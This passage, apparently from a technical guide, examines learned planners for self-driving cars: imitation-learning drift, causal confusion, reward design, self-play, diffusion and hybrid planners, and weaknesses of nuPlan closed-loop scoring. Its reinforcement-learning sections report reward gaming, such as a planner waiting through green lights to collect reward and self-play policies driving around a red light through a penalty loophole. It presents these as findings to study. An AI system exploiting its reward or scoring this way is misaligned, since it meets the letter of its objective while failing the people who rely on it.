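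The bound grows with the square of T, the number of decisions in a drive, because the planner can make its first mistake at any of the T decisions, and that mistake can spoil up to T decisions. At ten decisions a second, a 15-second drive has T = 150. With an error rate of 0.1%, the planner would make 0.15 mistakes on average if no mistake led to another, but the bound is 22.5. The bound is tight, meaning that in some problems mistakes do accumulate this fast, though they may accumulate more slowly in ordinary driving.

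A learned planner's mistakes matter less where the car can recover from them. If an expert who took over after a mistake could limit the extra cost to u, and ε is now measured in the situations that the planner's own driving leads to, the total extra cost is at most uTε, or 0.75 in the example if u is 5. A 20 cm drift is easy to correct on a wide road, but it uses up half of the car's 0.4 m clearance beside the parked vehicle on the narrow street.

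DAgger, a training method from Ross and colleagues, collects the data that this second bound requires. The planner drives, an expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the developer retrains the planner on all the data so far. On real roads, this would expose a human driver to the dangerous situations that a half-trained planner creates. Developers can use a simulator instead, or shift the car's position in recorded scenes so that the planner learns to return to its lane.

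The T² bound counts each action as right or wrong, which doesn't suit steering, because two steering angles almost never match exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that naturally damps out disturbances. The result covers any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action). It describes the worst case and assumes that the learner does not know how the system moves. Engineers know a car's own motion well, but not how other drivers will react to it.

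In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, a policy that generates actions by diffusion, a method explained below, drifted less than an ordinary imitation policy. Carrying out actions in blocks of four or eight reduced the drift further. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies such blocks and more varied training data as remedies. In traffic, though, a car moving at 10 m/s that commits to a block of eight 0.1-second steps travels 8 m before it can respond to anything new.

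Training error is a poor guide to safety. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the same planner several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The planners' errors on recorded driving were nearly identical, but their driving in simulation differed noticeably, and the versions that drove best often came from earlier in training. Versions tended to fail in different scenarios, so the team improved the results by switching between two of them at regular intervals. A retrained planner therefore needs its driving tests repeated, even if neither the code nor the data has changed.

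### Mistaking an effect for a cause

An imitation planner can also copy the right behaviour by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the human driver brakes, so a model can match the recordings almost perfectly by braking when the light is on. On the road, it would never start braking for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

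The car's own past motion can mislead a planner in the same way. In recordings of drivers waiting behind a parked vehicle, a car that was stationary a tenth of a second ago is nearly always still stationary. A planner that copies its last speed would fit those recordings well but might never set off. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared planners with and without a history of the car's positions. The planner with the history predicted held-out human driving better but had 6.49 collisions on average, against 3.38 for the planner without it.

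One remedy for a planner that relies on the wrong inputs is to train a single network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset drives well by asking an expert or by letting the network drive. A reviewer can apply a simpler version to a finished planner by changing one input at a time. If the planner still brakes when the pedestrian is removed from a scene, but no longer brakes when the car's speed history is removed, it is braking for the wrong reason.

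### Reinforcement learning and the design of rewards

A planner trained by reinforcement learning experiences the results of its own mistakes, so it avoids the drift described above. However, it learns whatever earns the most reward, which may not be what the designer wanted. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from retraining an earlier planner, Roach, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Roach's reward gave points at every step for driving at the correct speed, which is zero at a red light. Because lights in CARLA stay red for a long time, the planner sometimes learned to stay stopped through the green light and collect points during the next red.

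CaRL's reward is based on progress along the route:

r<sub>t</sub> = c<sub>t</sub> · Π p<sub>t</sub> − P

Here c<sub>t</sub> is the percentage of the route completed in one step. Each factor p<sub>t</sub> is 1 unless the car breaks a minor rule, such as the speed limit, in which case the factor falls below 1 and reduces the reward for that step. A collision or a red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts P = 1. A stationary car gets no reward, so waiting at a green light no longer increases the total.

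A reviewer can see the planner's incentives in this formula. A collision at the start of the route removes all 100 points, but one with 1% of the route left removes at most two. The penalty P is also the same for a scrape as for a high-speed crash. These features don't prove that the planner drives carelessly near its destination or ignores the severity of a collision, but they are reasons to test for both.

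The simple reward gives the planner less guidance, so it needs more experience. Increasing the training samples from 10 million to 300 million, with larger batches, raised CaRL's CARLA score from 31 to 64 out of 100. On nuPlan, a benchmark that simulates short drives based on recordings, CaRL scored 91.3 when other cars replayed their recorded motion and 90.6 when they reacted. The score of Diffusion Planner, an imitation planner, fell from 89.6 to 82.7 between the same two tests. Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL only in simulation and leave its transfer to real cars for future work.

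### Self-play and dependence on the simulator

Reinforcement learning needs other traffic to practise against. In self-play, copies of the same model drive all the vehicles, so the traffic improves along with the planner. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Apple did this with a simulator called GIGAFLOW. In under ten days on one eight-processor machine, the policy drove 1.6 billion simulated km without any human driving data. Each simulated driver had a random mix of rewards, so some were cautious and others ran red lights. No driver could see another's mix, so the policy had to cope with unpredictable traffic.

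The policy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained learned to merge in turn where lanes close and to pass a car that stops unexpectedly. In a long test, it averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, but it was driving among copies of itself, all set to put safety first, with less noise than in training. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 829,000 km per police-reported crash that they quote for American drivers. They say that their work largely leaves out perception and that claims about real roads must wait until someone transfers the policy to a real vehicle.

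A team in Estonia has tried to build on this for real streets. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller models on a map of Tartu. Their two models scored 30 and 29 on a CARLA benchmark where the Apple policy scored 93. Much of the value of their paper lies in its account of the failures:

| What the policy did | Likely cause |
|---|---|
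| Drove around a red light through the oncoming lane | The penalty applied only to crossing a line in the car's own lane |
| Let cars from the side road go first in 59% of 63 staged meetings | The reward did not cover giving way |
| Drove across in front of a walking pedestrian in 15% of crosswalk tests | The reward did not cover pedestrians' priority |
| Pulled out to pass with a car approaching, then stopped nose to nose | It relied on the other driver to cooperate |

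Cars from main and side roads met 63 times without colliding, because copies of the same policy drove both. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines, the outcome changed in only one case, so the policy seems to have developed its own convention for who goes first. That convention works among copies but would be dangerous with human drivers, who expect cars on the side road to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and adds a reward for resembling a model of human driving.

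The simulator's physics also matters. The Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the team varied how strongly each training vehicle responded to steering and acceleration. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for using only synthetic maps, although the Apple policy trained in it scored well on maps of real streets. That policy also had very few red-light violations with a seemingly similar reward, so model size or the amount of training may explain some of the Tartu failures. A developer should still treat the reward and the simulator as part of the planner's specification, and review both for loopholes before training starts.

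### Diffusion planners

Imitation can also fail when human drivers disagree. Suppose a car has broken down in the middle of a wide road, and half the recorded drivers pass 2 m to its left and half 2 m to its right. A model that minimises its average squared error will plan a path midway between those two paths, straight into the car.

A diffusion planner avoids this by generating one possible trajectory at a time. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, using a network trained on recorded trajectories with noise added. FlowDrive, a planner that appears again below, uses a related method called flow matching. In its basic form, training mixes a recorded trajectory x with noise z,

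x<sub>s</sub> = (1 − s)z + s·x, with s running from 0 to 1,

and the network learns the direction x − z that leads from the noise to the trajectory. Different noise can lead to a pass on the left or on the right.

A learned planner that generates plans from random noise can offer several distinct manoeuvres for other components to check and compare. But it may also plan differently each time it meets the same scene, so one successful test shows only that one sample was safe. Testers should record the noise so that they can reproduce failures, and should repeat each important scenario with new noise. If one sample in 200 is unsafe, a single run has a 99.5% chance of missing the problem, and testers need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

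### From sensors to trajectory

An end-to-end model produces a trajectory directly from camera images or other sensor data. Because perception doesn't have to pass a list of objects to planning, the plan can reflect details that such a list would lose, such as where a pedestrian is looking. Most end-to-end models learn by imitation and have the weaknesses of that method. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains one in simulated traffic with a version of DAgger, then adapts its perception to real images.

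Vision-language-action models are end-to-end models built on a language model, so they can also describe the scene or give reasons for a manoeuvre. Waymo's research model EMMA, based on Google's Gemini, produces trajectories, detected objects and road layout from camera images. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's researchers found that EMMA's poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements were obstacles to real-world use.

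Producing text takes time that a planner may not have. *RAD-LAD* reports 410 ms, or about four planning cycles, for an earlier driving model, DriveVLM. The paper's own language-based planner, LAD, works from a map and a list of objects rather than images. LAD needs 43 ms for a plan without reasoning, 102 ms with ten tokens of text (a few words) and 222 ms with forty. A safety monitor can interrupt the text at any point and still get a plan.

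Language helped LAD modestly. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios, training on questions and answers about driving raised the score from 68.90 to 70.77, whereas adding stationary objects such as cones and barriers to the inputs had raised it from 59.73 to 68.49. A sensible explanation also doesn't show that the plan follows from it, since *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* describes models that contain evidence of a hazard but fail to act on it.

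### Five places for a learned part

The more of the task a model takes over, the fewer intermediate results a reviewer can check.

| What the model does | What a reviewer can check separately | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts other road users | Forecasts against what people then did | How people would respond to a different move by the car |
| Proposes trajectories | Every proposal, against fixed limits | Whether a safe option is missing |
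| Scores trajectories | The proposals, and any limits applied before scoring | Why one manoeuvre ranks above another |
| Replaces the planner | The object list going in and the plan coming out | How the model chose the manoeuvre |
| Replaces the whole stack | The final trajectory, and any objects the model also reports | Whether the plan took those objects into account |

Prediction is the easiest place to start because every drive shows, a few seconds later, what road users actually did. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents Waymo's MotionLM, which treats the movements of several road users as a conversation in which each responds to the others. However, recordings are a poor test of such responses. If the car waited for an oncoming driver, the recording doesn't show what that driver would have done if the car had gone first.

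A model that only proposes trajectories is easy to constrain, since rule-based checks can reject any proposal. LAD chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, so engineers could check the acceleration and curvature of each one before the car leaves the factory. In the hybrid version, a second network adjusts the chosen trajectory, so engineers would also have to limit how much it can change.

A rule-based scorer can also reject a learned planner's better plan. Suppose the oncoming car on the narrow street is 110 m away, travelling at 10 m/s and starting to accelerate. The learned planner may detect the acceleration and propose waiting. A scorer that assumes constant speed calculates that passing needs only 100 m, and ranks passing above waiting because it makes more progress. Here the scorer needs the learned forecast too.

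A learned scorer has more influence than a learned proposer because it selects the final trajectory. It is safer to remove every trajectory that breaks a hard limit before the model ranks the rest. If the learned score is instead one term in a weighted sum, a high enough score can outweigh the penalty for a predicted collision.

Some models that replace the planner, such as CaRL and the GIGAFLOW policy, output only the next control action instead of a trajectory. That action covers a fraction of a second, which gives a checker little to examine. The checker must either assume what the car will do next, as Pek did by holding a human driver's input constant for six seconds, or test whether the car could still brake safely after this one action. A developer who wants to check trajectories at run time should choose a model that outputs them.

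### What the hybrids found

PDM-Closed won the nuPlan planning challenge in 2023, at a time when many researchers expected learned planners to win. It is still the usual baseline. In each cycle it generates 15 proposals, combining five target speeds with three positions (the lane centre and 1 m to either side). It sets the speed along each with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for keeping a distance from the car ahead. It then simulates each proposal, assuming that everyone else holds their speed, and picks the one with the highest score:

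score = (collision × drivable area × minimum progress) × (weighted sum of time to collision, direction, speed limit, progress and comfort)

The first three terms multiply the rest, so a zero for any of them rules the proposal out. On the narrow street, the 1 m offset would clear the parked vehicle by less than 9 cm. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, so its only other option is to wait. Adding a learned planner to its rules gave a nuPlan score of 92.77, compared with 92.84 for the rules alone. Learned planners have since caught up. In reactive traffic, the GIGAFLOW policy scores 93.8 and PDM-Closed about 92.

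*Mosaic*, whose shared checker appears above, combines PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a version of FlowDrive with rule-based selection. In each cycle, the better-scoring trajectory that passes the check wins. The paper separates the effect of the check from that of the choice:

| Version | Score in reactive traffic | At-fault collisions in 1,118 drives |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed as published | 92.18 | 25 |
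| FlowDrive* as published | 92.96 | 25 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 92.37 | 17 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 93.37 | 15 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 94.18 | 16 |

The second planner improved the driving but did not reduce collisions. Without the check, the two planners together collided more often than either did alone. Some of the check's effect comes from the harder emergency braking, at 8 m/s².

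The two planners failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. PDM-Closed's trajectory failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%. With independent failures, both would fail in about 0.0017% of steps, but both failed in 0.12%. Both planners face the same difficult scenes, and the check uses the same forecast for both. A safety argument should therefore use the measured rate of joint failure instead of multiplying the two rates.

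Another weakness is that the scoring barely penalizes a grazing contact, because it reduces a trajectory's score in proportion to how much the car would overlap the other road user. The separate check would reject such a trajectory only if the contact came within two seconds.

*RAD-LAD* began by improving the rules. Its rule-based planner, RAD, replans its route options in every cycle, can change lanes or use the opposite one, and relaxes some penalties when the road is blocked. On InterPlan, a benchmark of unusual scenarios such as crashed cars and roadworks, the results were as follows:

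| Planner | InterPlan score |
|---|---|
| LAD (learned) | 40 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 |
| RAD (improved rules) | 72 |
| RAD and LAD together | 74 |

Most of the gain came from adding manoeuvres that the rules had lacked. The version of InterPlan that *Mosaic* used has only 80 scenarios, so a two-point difference amounts to less than two scenarios and may be chance. RAD gets some of its proposals by grouping recorded human trajectories, so it isn't purely hand-written. Its rule relaxation needs its own safety tests, because mistaking a short queue for a blocked road could send the car into oncoming traffic.

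### What companies say about their own systems

Companies say where they put the learned part and the check in their software, but these descriptions are not test results.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned planner and a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories it generates. Large "teacher" models learn to drive, then train smaller "student" models that are fast enough for the car. The whole system is trained end to end, but it also produces explicit objects and road features, which Waymo says make it possible to check safety while driving. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same model combining camera, lidar and radar data and producing both driving actions and predictions of other road users.

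Waymo (2026) calls the validation layer non-negotiable for driving without a human standby and describes it as "AI-based", which sets it apart from checkers built on formulas or reachable sets, whose rules a reviewer can read. A learned check can recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for, but it needs its own evidence. In particular, a reviewer should ask whether it shares training data or sensor inputs with the planner.

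PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, trains its planner partly by self-play. According to PlusAI (2026), the planner generates several trajectories, and a layer called Guardrails screens them for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. Mobileye's RSS and NVIDIA's Safety Force Field, both covered above, are hand-written checks that could also screen a planner's output, regardless of how the developer trained it.

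Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end models. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argues in an interview for the article that such systems introduce risks because even the best AI models still hallucinate. He is assessing Waymo's rivals, so his view is not neutral. Understanding AI sees less of a difference between Waymo and Tesla because both now use models trained end to end. Waymo says the separate check on the trajectory sets its system apart.

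### Reading the rules or learning the interactions

The argument for using a learned planner is that nobody can list every interaction. PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner for CARLA, outscores the learned planner CaRL by 73 to 64, but partly because it applies special rules for the next type of scenario, which it reads from the simulator and no real car could know this way. The GIGAFLOW policy learned to respond to what a nearby driver did, turning left if an oncoming car yielded and waiting if it did not, without a rule for either case.

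The argument for rule-based planners is that engineers can find and fix their mistakes. When PDM-Closed got stuck behind obstacles, the RAD team could see that it had no lane-change proposals and add them. The Tartu team could find its red-light loophole only by watching recordings, and to fix it would have to change the reward, retrain the policy and test everything again. Readable rules can still combine in unexpected ways. In one case, two cost terms cancelled out and left a car standing behind a box.

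Much of the disagreement depends on whether hard cases mostly arise because the planner lacks a manoeuvre, which rules can supply, or mostly require judgements about people. The nuPlan results favour the first view, but the benchmark is a weak test of how well a planner makes such judgements. In its reactive mode, IDM controls the other cars, and PDM-Closed uses the same model to generate its own proposals. IDM doesn't simulate drivers waving someone through or hesitating at a merge, so a planner that could account for such behaviour would gain little in this mode.

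To help decide where to use a learned planner in a particular ODD, a developer can first give the rule-based planner every manoeuvre the ODD requires, then measure what a learned component adds. For the freeway lane closure, rules can cover stopping before the cones and checking the gap, while a learned predictor might help judge whether the driver behind will let the car in. If the prediction is wrong, the gap rule still applies, and the car stops at the cones instead of forcing its way in.

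## Measuring driving performance in closed-loop simulation

A developer who adds a learned component to a planner needs to know whether the vehicle drives better with it. An open-loop test is the easiest to run, but a planner can do well in one and still drive badly.

### Open-loop error and actual driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports open-loop and closed-loop scores, each from 0 to 100, for the same planners on nuPlan. The open-loop score depends on how close the planned positions and headings are to the human driver's over the next eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds.

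| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM (follows the lane and the car ahead) | 38 | 77 |
| IDM with a tenth of the acceleration | 48 | 54 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed plus a learned correction) | 84 | 92 |

PDM-Open, a small neural network, had the best open-loop score, although its only inputs are the lane centre and the car's own recent motion. It receives no information about pedestrians, so it cannot brake for them.

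nuPlan's controller follows only the first two seconds of each plan, and PDM-Hybrid applies its learned correction only after that point. The correction therefore doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove. When the team applied it to the whole plan, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

In one scenario, IDM took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open planned along the human's lane, but once it was driving, its small errors accumulated and it left the road. The choice of test data can also inflate a planner's score. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) found that 73.9% of nuScenes, a common open-loop dataset, is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

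Newer open-loop tests predict closed-loop performance better by scoring each plan on safety and progress instead of on its distance from the human driver's trajectory. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for models that drive from sensor data. Distance error had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance across seven models. The score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks four-second plans for collisions and progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance across eight models.

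The collision part of that score had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight models did almost equally well on it. SafeDrive had the best collision result but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to slow driving, but that explanation doesn't fit their data well. Two models that made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM outscored it in closed-loop driving, and the closed-loop scoring they used reports slow driving separately. A developer can use a test like NAVSIM to screen new versions quickly, but still needs closed-loop tests to see how they drive.

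### How nuPlan calculates the closed-loop score

Each simulated drive gets eight sub-scores between 0 and 1. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, published the weights, and *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives the thresholds. Four of the sub-scores multiply everything else:

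| Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; ½ for a static object such as a cone |
| Drivable area | 0 if the car leaves it |
| Driving direction | 0 for more than 6 m against oncoming traffic; ½ for more than 2 m |
| Making progress | 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the human driver's distance |

The other four form a weighted average:

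| Sub-score | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, T | 5 | 1 if it always stays above 0.95 s, otherwise 0 |
| Progress, P | 5 | Distance covered as a share of the human driver's, up to 1 |
| Speed limit, S | 4 | Falls with the size and duration of any speeding |
| Comfort, C | 2 | 1 if acceleration, jerk and similar values stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

With M as the product of the four multipliers, the score for a drive is

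100 × M × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16

and the benchmark score is the mean over all drives.

Suppose a planner drives the narrow street twice. The first time, the oncoming car holds its speed. The planner waits, passes safely and covers 90% of the human driver's distance, so it scores 100 × (5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 96.9. The second time, the oncoming driver speeds up and the planner hits the car head-on. The planner covers the full distance comfortably and within the speed limit, so its weighted average is 100 × (0 + 5 + 4 + 2)/16 = 68.8, but the collision multiplies this by zero.

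If the planner has 99 drives like the first and one like the second, its average is 95.9. A more careful planner that never collides but covers only 80% of the distance scores 93.8. The planner that crashes ranks higher, and would even with three crashes in 100 drives. On nuPlan's usual set of 1,118 drives, one collision lowers the average by less than 0.1 points, the same amount as eight uncomfortable drives.

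The planner in *Mosaic* scored an average of 94.18, with 16 at-fault collisions. *Mosaic* examines each collision. In five, the car began the drive already in a collision or about to have an unavoidable one. Another five involved false or unstable detections in the recordings, and in two the other vehicle was to blame. The remaining four came from the planner's constant-speed forecast and from perception noise. A collision count therefore needs checking, and because the team was judging its own planner, a reviewer should watch the recordings too.

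The scores need careful interpretation. A planner that drives straight ahead at constant speed scored 37 in Karnchanachari and colleagues' reactive test. PDM-Closed ranks its own proposals with nearly the same formula as the benchmark, including the weights, so its score is high partly because it was built for the test.

### Replayed, rule-following and learned traffic

A closed-loop score also depends on what the other cars do when the planner departs from the recording.

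**Replayed traffic** follows recorded human movements, but the cars do not react to the planner. If the planner brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit its vehicle, which is one reason nuPlan counts only at-fault collisions. The *2023 nuPlan challenge*, by Motional, which made the benchmark, acknowledges that the simulation can become unrealistic once the planner departs from the recorded drive. A planner that drives faster than the original driver can also meet objects that appear suddenly, because the recording contains only what the original car had detected by that time.

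**Rule-following traffic** uses IDM to set each car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v<sub>0</sub>)<sup>δ</sup> − (s\*/s)²], with s\* = s<sub>0</sub> + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v<sub>0</sub> its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. Dauner and colleagues list these values for their IDM planner: a = 1 m/s², b = 3 m/s², s<sub>0</sub> = 1 m, T = 1.5 s and δ = 4.

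A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s and a desired gap s\* of 16 m, brakes at 3.2 m/s² if the planner cuts in 8 m ahead at the same speed. If the planner leaves only 5 m, the IDM car brakes at 9.4 m/s², about as hard as a dry road allows. It responds at once, whereas a human driver might need 1.5 seconds, so the simulation may never show that forcing a merge is dangerous. Before the merge, the IDM car doesn't react, because it considers only its own lane. In nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording even when the cars react.

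**Learned traffic** uses a model trained on recorded driving to move the other cars. SMART, for example, predicts each car's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. These cars can change lanes, make room for a merging vehicle or pull over, but how well they do so depends on the quality of the model.

### When the traffic model changes the ranking

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced nuPlan's rule-following cars with learned ones. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, did the same with SMART. Both used a test set of hard scenarios:

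| Planner | Peng: rule-following | Peng: learned | Hagedorn: rule-following | Hagedorn: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed human driver | 68.8 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76.1 | 67.4 | 76 | 72 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |

In nuPlan-R, PlanTF scored 15 points below PDM-Closed in rule-following traffic but 6 points above it in learned traffic. In the other team's tests, which used SMART for the learned traffic, PDM-Closed kept a lead of 16 points. The two teams' results in rule-following traffic agree to within about a point, so the difference between their findings must come mainly from the learned traffic.

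The change in ranking in nuPlan-R applies only to hard scenarios. On a random set, PDM-Closed still scored highest, with 90.6 points. The hard set is also especially demanding for PDM-Closed, because its scenarios were selected as the ones in which that planner had scored lowest.

PDM-Closed and PlanTF had serious failures about equally often in the hard drives of nuPlan-R. PDM-Closed avoided a score of zero in 80.9% of these drives and PlanTF in 79.4%, a difference of about four drives. PlanTF scored higher overall because it averaged 92 in the drives that did not score zero, compared with 83 for PDM-Closed. This lead came from progress, comfort and similar measures, which matter to passengers but are weak evidence of greater safety.

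The replayed human driver repeats what a person did in response to the original cars, so it scores badly when the simulated cars behave differently. Its score of 68.8 in rule-following traffic is useful for checking how far that traffic departs from the recording, but it is not evidence that PDM-Closed drives better than a person.

### Is learned traffic more realistic?

Two studies provide evidence that simulated cars match recorded traffic more closely when a learned model controls them than when they follow fixed rules. Peng and colleagues compared times to collision in simulated and recorded traffic, and the mismatch for their learned cars was about a quarter of that for rule-following cars. Hagedorn and colleagues report that cars controlled by SMART, a learned model, were on average 0.75 m from their recorded positions over eight seconds, compared with 9.6 m for cars controlled by the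 rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

A learned planner may score well because the traffic model was trained on the same kind of data. Karnchanachari and colleagues raise the equivalent concern about IDM traffic, which may favour planners built on IDM. Shared training data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it should also have helped planners trained by imitation, but with SMART traffic those planners lost 5.2 points on average on ordinary scenarios, while rule-based planners lost 2.0.

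A more likely explanation for PlanTF's gain is that nuPlan-R's traffic stays close to the recordings. Only the cars that interact most with the planner use the learned model, and the rest replay their recorded movements. On the random set, the replayed human driver scored 94.3 and PlanTF 85.0, close to their scores of 94 and 85 in fully replayed traffic on a different set of ordinary scenarios. Traffic that stays close to the recordings would favour imitation planners, which tend to go where the recorded driver went. Jaeger and colleagues report that Diffusion Planner scores lower in IDM traffic than in replayed traffic, which fits this explanation.

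Peng and colleagues tested the realism of their traffic with Diffusion Planner controlling the car, so the tests do not show how realistic the traffic is around a planner that drives less like a person. SMART's cars always make the most probable movement, which leaves out the unlikely movements that cause many accidents.

A better test would use recordings in which a driver did something unusual, such as cutting in late, and check whether the simulated cars respond as the real ones did. Those recordings must not be in the traffic model's training data. Until such results exist, a developer should test in all three kinds of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does, and investigate any planner that does well in only one.

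### Validating the simulator

The simulated car and its sensors need validation, as does the simulated traffic. No simulator matches reality exactly, so validation tests whether the gap is small enough for the intended task, as *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) explains.

Suppose a simulated car brakes to a stop from 20 m/s, but the real car's brakes take 0.3 seconds longer to respond. The real car would travel 6 m further. It would still stop safely if the simulated car had stopped with a margin of 15 m before an obstacle, but it would hit the obstacle if the margin had been 2 m. The developer therefore has to compare the simulator's error with the margin in each result, and repeat the closest cases on a track.

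To measure that error, engineers can drive a real car through a set of manoeuvres on a track, give the simulated car the same steering and braking commands, and compare the paths and stopping distances. They should keep some manoeuvres out of the data used to tune the model, because a close match on the tuning data doesn't show that the model is accurate for other manoeuvres.

nuPlan moves the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which assumes that the tyres never slip. With a wheelbase L and steering angle φ, the sideways acceleration is

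v² tan φ / L

At 15 m/s, with L = 2.8 m and the wheels turned by 0.1 radians (about 6°), the model gives a sideways acceleration of 8.1 m/s². A road with a friction coefficient of 0.6 allows only 5.9 m/s², so a swerve this sharp can succeed in the simulator but would make a real car slide. The model is adequate for gentle driving on dry roads, and the developer should state the speed and sideways acceleration up to which the track data support it. Developers can also put a real car on a track among simulated vehicles, as Pek did. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) cites several methods of this kind.

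nuPlan has no simulated sensors and gives the planner a list of objects. Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the objects' sizes and positions, which lowered one learned planner's score from 67 to 64. They did not remove any objects, so the result doesn't cover missed detections. In a simulator that generates camera or radar data, engineers can compare that data with real recordings or check whether the perception software performs equally well on both. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* cites Virtual KITTI, which compared object tracking in real video with tracking in virtual copies of the same scenes.

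Developers can also test new software by replaying sensor data recorded on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that such recordings can replace new driving only if the test does not require the vehicle's final hardware. It also notes that small errors in a simulation model can have large effects on the results. World models, which are simulators that generate the scene with a neural network, need the same scrutiny and are the subject of *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026).

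The developer should list the conditions that the simulator does not cover. nuPlan's recordings come from four cities and exclude night and heavy rain, so no nuPlan score supports a safety claim for an operational design domain (ODD) that includes either condition. The 1,118 drives usually used for testing total less than five hours.

### What to measure besides the score

A developer needs several measures that the nuPlan score leaves out or reduces to a pass or fail:

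| Measure | Gap in the score | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | No sub-score for red lights, stop signs or right of way | A violation score for each rule in the ODD |
| Near misses | A time to collision of 1 s counts the same as 10 s | The lowest time to collision and the smallest clearance in each drive |
| Severity | Hitting a car at 1 m/s or 15 m/s gives zero | Impact speed and who was hit |
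| Other collisions | Being hit from behind costs nothing | Every collision, with the braking that preceded it |
| Needless stops | Stopping lowers the score only through lost progress and discomfort | Stops and hard braking with no hazard, per hour |

Some newer benchmarks partly fill the first gap. NAVSIM's extended score gives a drive zero for a traffic-light violation, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) also lists a weight for lane keeping. Scoring rules can also be too strict. A planner that uses the empty oncoming lane to pass a double-parked lorry at 10 m/s would score zero on nuPlan, although a human driver might reasonably do the same.

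Near misses are useful because they are more common than collisions and can show earlier that a planner is getting worse. Finding them all requires measuring clearance as well as time to collision. A car that passes a parked vehicle on a narrow street with 5 cm to spare is never on a collision course, so only the clearance shows how close it came.

Testers should count needless stops separately because they lower the score so little. A car that covers a quarter of the human driver's distance but does everything else perfectly scores 76.6. To decide whether a stop was needless, testers can rerun the drive from the moment before the planner braked, with the car holding its speed. They should count the stop as needless if nothing would have come close to the car in any of the three kinds of traffic and no rule required it to stop.

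## Testing robustness to new places, disturbances and adversarial traffic

The usual nuPlan drives come from the same cities as the learned planners' training data, and the simulated car responds to every command exactly as its model predicts. A real vehicle may have to drive on unfamiliar streets, or in a crosswind that changes how it responds. Testers can add such conditions for every planner, or search for situations in which one particular planner fails.

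### New cities

Canevaro and colleagues, whose overall scores appear above, converted drone recordings from four German cities and San Francisco into nuPlan's format. Drone footage shows road users that a recording car could not have detected, so a planner that leaves the recorded path is less likely to drive through a space that was occupied but appears empty in the data.

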